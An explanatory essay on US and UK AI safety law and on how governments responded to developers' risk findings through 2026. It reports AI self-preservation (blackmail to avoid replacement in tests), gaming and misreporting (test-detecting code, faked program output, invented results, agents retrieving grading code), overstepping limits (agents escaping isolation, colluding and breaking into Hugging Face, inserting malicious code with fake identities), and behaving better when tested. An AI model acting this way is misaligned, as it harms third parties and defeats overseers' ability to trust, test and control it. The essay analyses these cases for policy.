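Legislators also weakened SB 53's incident reporting rules shortly before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, several types of incident would now count only if they caused actual harm. Lawmakers had passed SB 53 to produce evidence about loss of control. The best example so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet the threshold for a report.

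Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted that without clear rules, oversight of a new technology would fall to the courts.

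### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the month the California Report came out. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and brought the law close to California's. Legislators replaced the original cost threshold with California's division between frontier developers and large ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

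New York's law is stricter than California's. It gives developers three days to report an incident instead of 15, and it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules. The rulemaking power could matter more over time, because the office can respond to new evidence without waiting for the legislature.

### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Supporters pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that a second attempt failed in the autumn, around the time a draft executive order with a similar aim was leaked.

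On 11 December, Trump signed the final order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. None of his three reasons bears on whether SB 53 is needed.

Trump's first reason was that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", but SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His second was that states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. His only example was a Colorado law on discrimination, and SB 53 does not tell developers what a model should say. His third reason, that some states regulate business beyond their borders, is the most relevant to California, because a safety framework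 written for one state will usually govern a model sold in all of them. But this is a legal objection that does not depend on how dangerous the technology is.

These claims are assertions on the four-grade scale. Trump gave no figure for the cost of compliance and did not mention biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. He had already declared state regulation excessive when he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the onerous laws. He told his officials to draft a national law that left states free to protect children, but he did not ask them to exempt state laws on catastrophic risk.

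The administration gave a similar defence in 2026. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), it warned of "woke" laws in Democratic states and named the RAISE Act as an example. The Act concerns catastrophic harm, which this warning did not address.

### What a patchwork costs

The best case against state laws is stronger than the one Trump made. A developer that serves the whole country has to follow the strictest rule in force anywhere, so one state's mistake can affect everyone. The International Center for Law and Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* argued that overlapping laws impose contradictory demands and deprive companies of the savings from selling one product nationally. States also copy one another before they know whether a rule works. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* gives the example of a California requirement to label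 AI-generated content. Newsom asked legislators to fix it before it took effect, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. Critics can add that much of the research on biological weapons is classified, so a state office is poorly placed to judge a developer's claims.

This argument usually cites the number of bills. Legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, and 150 had become law the year before, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). These counts measure legislative activity and are weak evidence of companies' costs. They also combine very different laws, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

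Complying with state safety laws could be a serious cost for the smallest companies covered but a trivial one for the leading developers. As an invented example, suppose a developer employed 50 people full-time on this work, at $400,000 each. That would cost $20 million a year, which is 4% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.1% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

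The claim that state laws contradict each other is also weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. Illinois passed a third frontier law in mid-2026, which adds the yearly independent audits that California had dropped, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that the three states' laws share definitions and core duties and form a coherent system. A company can meet both California's and New York's incident deadlines by reporting within three days. SB 53 also lets California accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

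Some people who usually favour light regulation have accepted this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the US Action Plan, joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53. The study described the law as a first step and called for better testing and fuller incident reports in California.

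Nobody has measured the benefit of these laws either. It would come from preventing a catastrophe or from giving legislators the information to write better laws. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

### The laws at the end of 2026

Congress had passed no law overriding the states by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure had fallen mainly on Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled.

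The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. An early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

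On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. The California Report describes the opposite outcome for tobacco, where weak federal rules displaced stronger state ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances, but Congress would still have to decide who judges whether a state's law is stricter.

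## Developers' own risk findings and how governments responded

California and New York now require the largest developers to report on the dangers of their models. In 2025, before either law took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published several such findings. Some were dangerous-capability findings, which suggested that a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. Governments treated these as security matters, testing the companies' safeguards and in one case calling witnesses. Others were findings of misalignment, or unintended behaviour. The best known came from a test in which models resorted to blackmail. Neither the American nor the British government is known to have issued a statement or rule in response. Misalignment became a concern for public authorities mainly in 2026, after AI agents under test had acted against real organisations.

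### Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's own policy requires added safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction, and for any model that the company cannot yet show is far enough below that level.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Every participant made at least one critical error, but the average score was 25% without the model and 63% with it, or 2.53 times as high. That ratio was just under 2.8, the highest at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable.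 It considered the risk significantly higher from a ratio of 5.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the ratio could have been from about 1.3 to 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but they lie on opposite sides of Anthropic's limits. Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, the model's best score in five attempts was 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic counted as a sign of danger. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the company's previous model and well below the warning level of 27.

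Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Separate AI systems checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked dangerous ones. The company also limited how fast data could leave its computers, so that a thief would need longer to copy the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected to improve them with practice. The document cites the International AI Safety Report on how AI lowers some barriers to biological weapons.

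Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the American and British institutes both tested it for risks from weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since February 2024. These arrangements predate the finding, so they are not evidence that it changed anything in government. Neither country is known to have made a rule in response.

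### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion on 17 July, six days before the White House published the US Action Plan. Its new product, ChatGPT Agent, could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. On OpenAI's scale, a "High" biological rating means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this but would treat it as High anyway. Each of its recent models had been slightly better than the last, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold.

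Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of work, but it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI found less effect on novices. It gave people with scientific training outside biology two one-hour quizzes about making dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT Agent for the other. For one biological agent, the average score was 51% with ChatGPT Agent and 45% with search engines. For the other, it was 37% with ChatGPT Agent and 38% with search engines. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. A written quiz also cannot measure whether people could do the work in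 a laboratory.

Governments were more closely involved this time. UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, had begun testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. It found seven attacks that could reliably get past them, and OpenAI fixed all seven. CAISI, its American counterpart, found two security flaws in the product. An attacker who combined them with planted instructions could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

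OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers advantages that real attackers lack, including access to the private reasoning of its monitoring systems. By the end of testing, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. These tests are good evidence about whether a user can extract dangerous answers from the product, but they do not measure how much those answers would help an attacker.

On 25 September NIST (2025), the US agency that houses CAISI, announced that the centre had helped OpenAI and Anthropic identify security problems, and referred readers to both companies' accounts. It presented the testing as a way to promote "secure AI innovation".

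In August, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in the biological and chemical domain. Two days after its release, David Sacks wrote that the doomers had been wrong and offered four observations, none of which concerned biological weapons.

### Models that resorted to blackmail

Anthropic carried out its first broad assessment of misalignment on Claude Opus 4. In one group of tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's testers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, the model threatened in 84% of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The rate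 was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the company's managers. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit, and that the model nearly always openly described what it was doing. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was not a major new risk.

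Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic blamed the result largely on the version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and mostly corrected this through further training before releasing the model to the public.

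In June, Anthropic published a wider study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The similar results suggest that the cause lies in how developers train their models rather than in a fault of one product. Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

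The system cards also contained less dramatic findings that were closer to what happened a year later. Claude Opus 4 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, in one case by writing code that detected which test was running and returned the expected result. ChatGPT Agent could not run a biology design program its testers had asked it to use, so it wrote substitutes and presented their output as the program's.

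The US Action Plan did not address any of these findings, and it asked CAISI to look for malicious behaviour only in foreign models. British ministers acknowledged the general danger in Parliament, but not in response to the blackmail tests.

### The espionage campaign

The fourth finding concerned a real attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, reported that hackers had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

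The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. They deceived it by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. They relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so the novelty was how little human labour they needed. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

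Outsiders cannot check most of this account. The published report omits technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could use to test the attribution to China. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is hundreds of times slower. The correction doesn't affect the claim that Claude did most of the work, but it is a reason to want a second source for the other figures.

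Anthropic had concluded in May that Claude Opus 4 lacked catastrophically risky cyber abilities, and OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent below High for cyberattack in July. Espionage against a few organisations is not a catastrophe, and Anthropic did not describe it as one, but hackers can evidently gain a great deal from a model that is still below its developer's warning level.

Congress responded within two weeks. Three Republican chairmen announced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) that they had asked the three companies to appear at a joint hearing on 17 December. The committee based its request to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's own report, and according to CyberScoop it commended the company for disclosing the attack. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese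 AI cyberattack* (2025) noted that this would be the first time an Anthropic executive appeared before Congress about the attack. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities, testified in Amodei's place.

### Which findings governments took up

| Finding | Developer's conclusion | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, May | It could not rule out the danger | The American and British institutes tested the model before release, under existing agreements |
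| Blackmail tests, May and June | Not a major new risk | No known statement or rule |
| ChatGPT Agent and biological weapons, July | No definitive evidence, but a High rating as a precaution | UK AISI tested the biological safeguards, CAISI tested the product's security, and NIST publicised the work |
| Espionage campaign, November | A real and largely automated attack | A congressional committee called the company to a hearing |

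The pattern fits the idea that governments treated dangerous-capability findings as security matters and set misalignment findings aside, but it rests on only four cases and has other possible explanations.

One explanation for the different responses is that governments already had agencies to deal with misuse. A homeland security committee could take up a report about hackers, and biosecurity officials could take up one about pathogens. No comparable office existed for a model that threatens its operator. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also hadn't included misalignment in the examples of "demonstrable risks" he gave CAISI.

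The findings also differed in strength. The espionage campaign had real victims and a foreign suspect, and it led to the only hearing. The blackmail had no real victims or foreign suspect, and Anthropic, which discovered it, said it was not a major new risk. An official who read the whole system card could reasonably have put biological weapons first. That would justify giving misalignment a lower priority, but it is a weak reason to ignore it, because Anthropic also wrote that concerns about misalignment had become more plausible as its models became more capable.

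None of the four findings led to a federal rule in 2025. The institutes depended on companies to volunteer their models, and the companies decided what to publish. Google and OpenAI both drew criticism that spring for late or missing system cards, according to Fortune (2025). In California, however, legislators relied on scholars who had cited system cards.

### Artificial scenarios and incomplete evidence

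The most common objection to the blackmail tests is that they were artificial. Fortune accepted that the scenario was contrived, but thought it showed that the model could reason strategically and unethically when it had no ethical options. Both points are correct. Car crash tests are also staged, to find out what would happen in a real crash. The 84% figure is therefore evidence about what the model might do in a desperate situation, but it doesn't measure how often models will face one or the chance of blackmail in ordinary use.

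Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the June study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Critics who dismiss alarming results because the scenario was unrealistic should be equally careful with reassuring results.

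A different objection to the biological findings is that the evidence was incomplete, which Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted. Neither company showed that its model could help a novice build a working weapon, and both relied on written plans and answers instead of laboratory work. Anthropic also kept some of its thresholds and results secret for security reasons. Officials could reasonably say that the danger remained unproven.

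Given these gaps, the danger could be larger or smaller than it appears. OpenAI warned that its tests measured the minimum a model could do, since a determined user might find better ways to use it. The decision then depends on the consequences of being wrong. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists and add to computing costs, while missing ones could contribute to a pandemic. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. That reasoning supports precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, but a ban on the product would need stronger evidence.

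The American government could more easily have checked Anthropic's espionage report, because it has its own intelligence on Chinese hackers and Anthropic had notified the authorities. Officials could have confirmed or disputed the attribution without revealing much about their methods.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made the best-known attack on a developer's motives on 14 October 2025, shortly after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was shaping regulation to serve its own interests. He also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

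Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted start-ups from its main requirements. Amodei preferred a single national standard to separate state laws. He added that Anthropic had praised much of the US Action Plan and held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

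The first part of the charge is that Anthropic wanted regulation that would help it against competitors. Anthropic did lobby for SB 53, and it may gain from a reputation for being careful. But the law puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so the charge is a weak account of how Anthropic would shut out small competitors.

The second claim is that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it opposed SB 53. If the warnings about biological weapons had come from a wish for regulation, OpenAI should have been more reassuring, but it made the same precautionary judgement two months after Anthropic. Their agreement does not rule out exaggeration, because both companies might have an interest in appearing to have built something powerful.

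Sacks did not ask for Anthropic's tests to be repeated, which would have been a better response to doubts about its motives. Other researchers could run the blackmail scenarios because Anthropic released the code. CAISI could have repeated the biological trial with more participants and published a summary, which would have settled more than an argument about Anthropic's intentions.

Other Republicans did not share his distrust. Six weeks after he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, the House committee treated the company's account of Chinese hackers as reliable enough for a hearing. Anthropic's interests had not changed, and it had a commercial reason to publicise the attack, since it argued in the same report that security teams needed AI like Claude for defence.

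### The Hugging Face break-in and the British tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

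On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

These 2026 agents resembled the model that wrote code to recognise a test in 2025 more than the one that blackmailed an engineer. They were trying to get a good score and were not threatened with replacement. But they attacked another company, while the 2025 model's cheating affected only a programming exercise.

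A British disclosure followed in August. UK AISI had been running a fictional hacking scenario with models from both companies. In 122 runs it counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, according to Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

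UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet, and Anthropic said its model's safeguards had been removed, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect ordinary use. The 19 actions are therefore limited evidence of how products on sale behave. But nobody had told the agents to deceive a stranger or arranged for deception to be their only option, so the main objection to the blackmail tests is much weaker here. The institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

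UK AISI came across the behaviour during a routine test of hacking ability, so the British government learned of this misalignment through its security work. This supports Peter Kyle's assurance that renaming the institute would not end its work on dangers from the models themselves. It also suggests that findings about capability and misalignment are harder to separate than the responses of 2025 implied, since an agent that hacks without permission is both capable and misaligned.

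On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, earlier system cards may become evidence. A court could decide that a faked program output in 2025 was too minor to make a break-in foreseeable. If it finds that the output did make one foreseeable, developers will have a reason to publish less about misalignment unless the law requires them to report it.

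### Washington's control of new models

The American government had already changed its approach to new models by the time of the break-in. The US Action Plan had included no measure that would delay an American company's release, but in June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He said the order created no licensing requirement.

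On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described this as licensing in practice. The description is fair, because a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best models for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a government request, even when compliance is voluntary.

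The administration acted against Anthropic over national security, the kind of danger the White House had named in 2025. It was now willing to go further to prevent that danger, but it had not adopted the whole case for AI safety. It took these measures a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot explain them.

The new arrangements were less helpful to Britain. In 2025 Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to its systems at various stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In September 2026 it kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing while selected American organisations could use the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI can test the model later, but its findings will come too late for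 Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Britain has not passed the law it promised in 2025, so the institute still needs companies' consent to test their models.

Officials have cited developers' findings on particular subjects. The House committee relied on Anthropic's espionage report, and NIST referred to the companies' accounts of CAISI's tests. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials relied on Anthropic's results, CAISI's tests or classified intelligence for the measures of June 2026. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

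The government's public case for withdrawing the models is an assertion on the four-grade scale. Some secrecy is justified, because detailed results could help an attacker. But when NIST published CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek's models, it included scores and described the method, and it could do something similar for American models without publishing the attacks. Readers could then judge whether the danger that led to the withdrawal was "demonstrable", as Lutnick had said CAISI's concerns would be.
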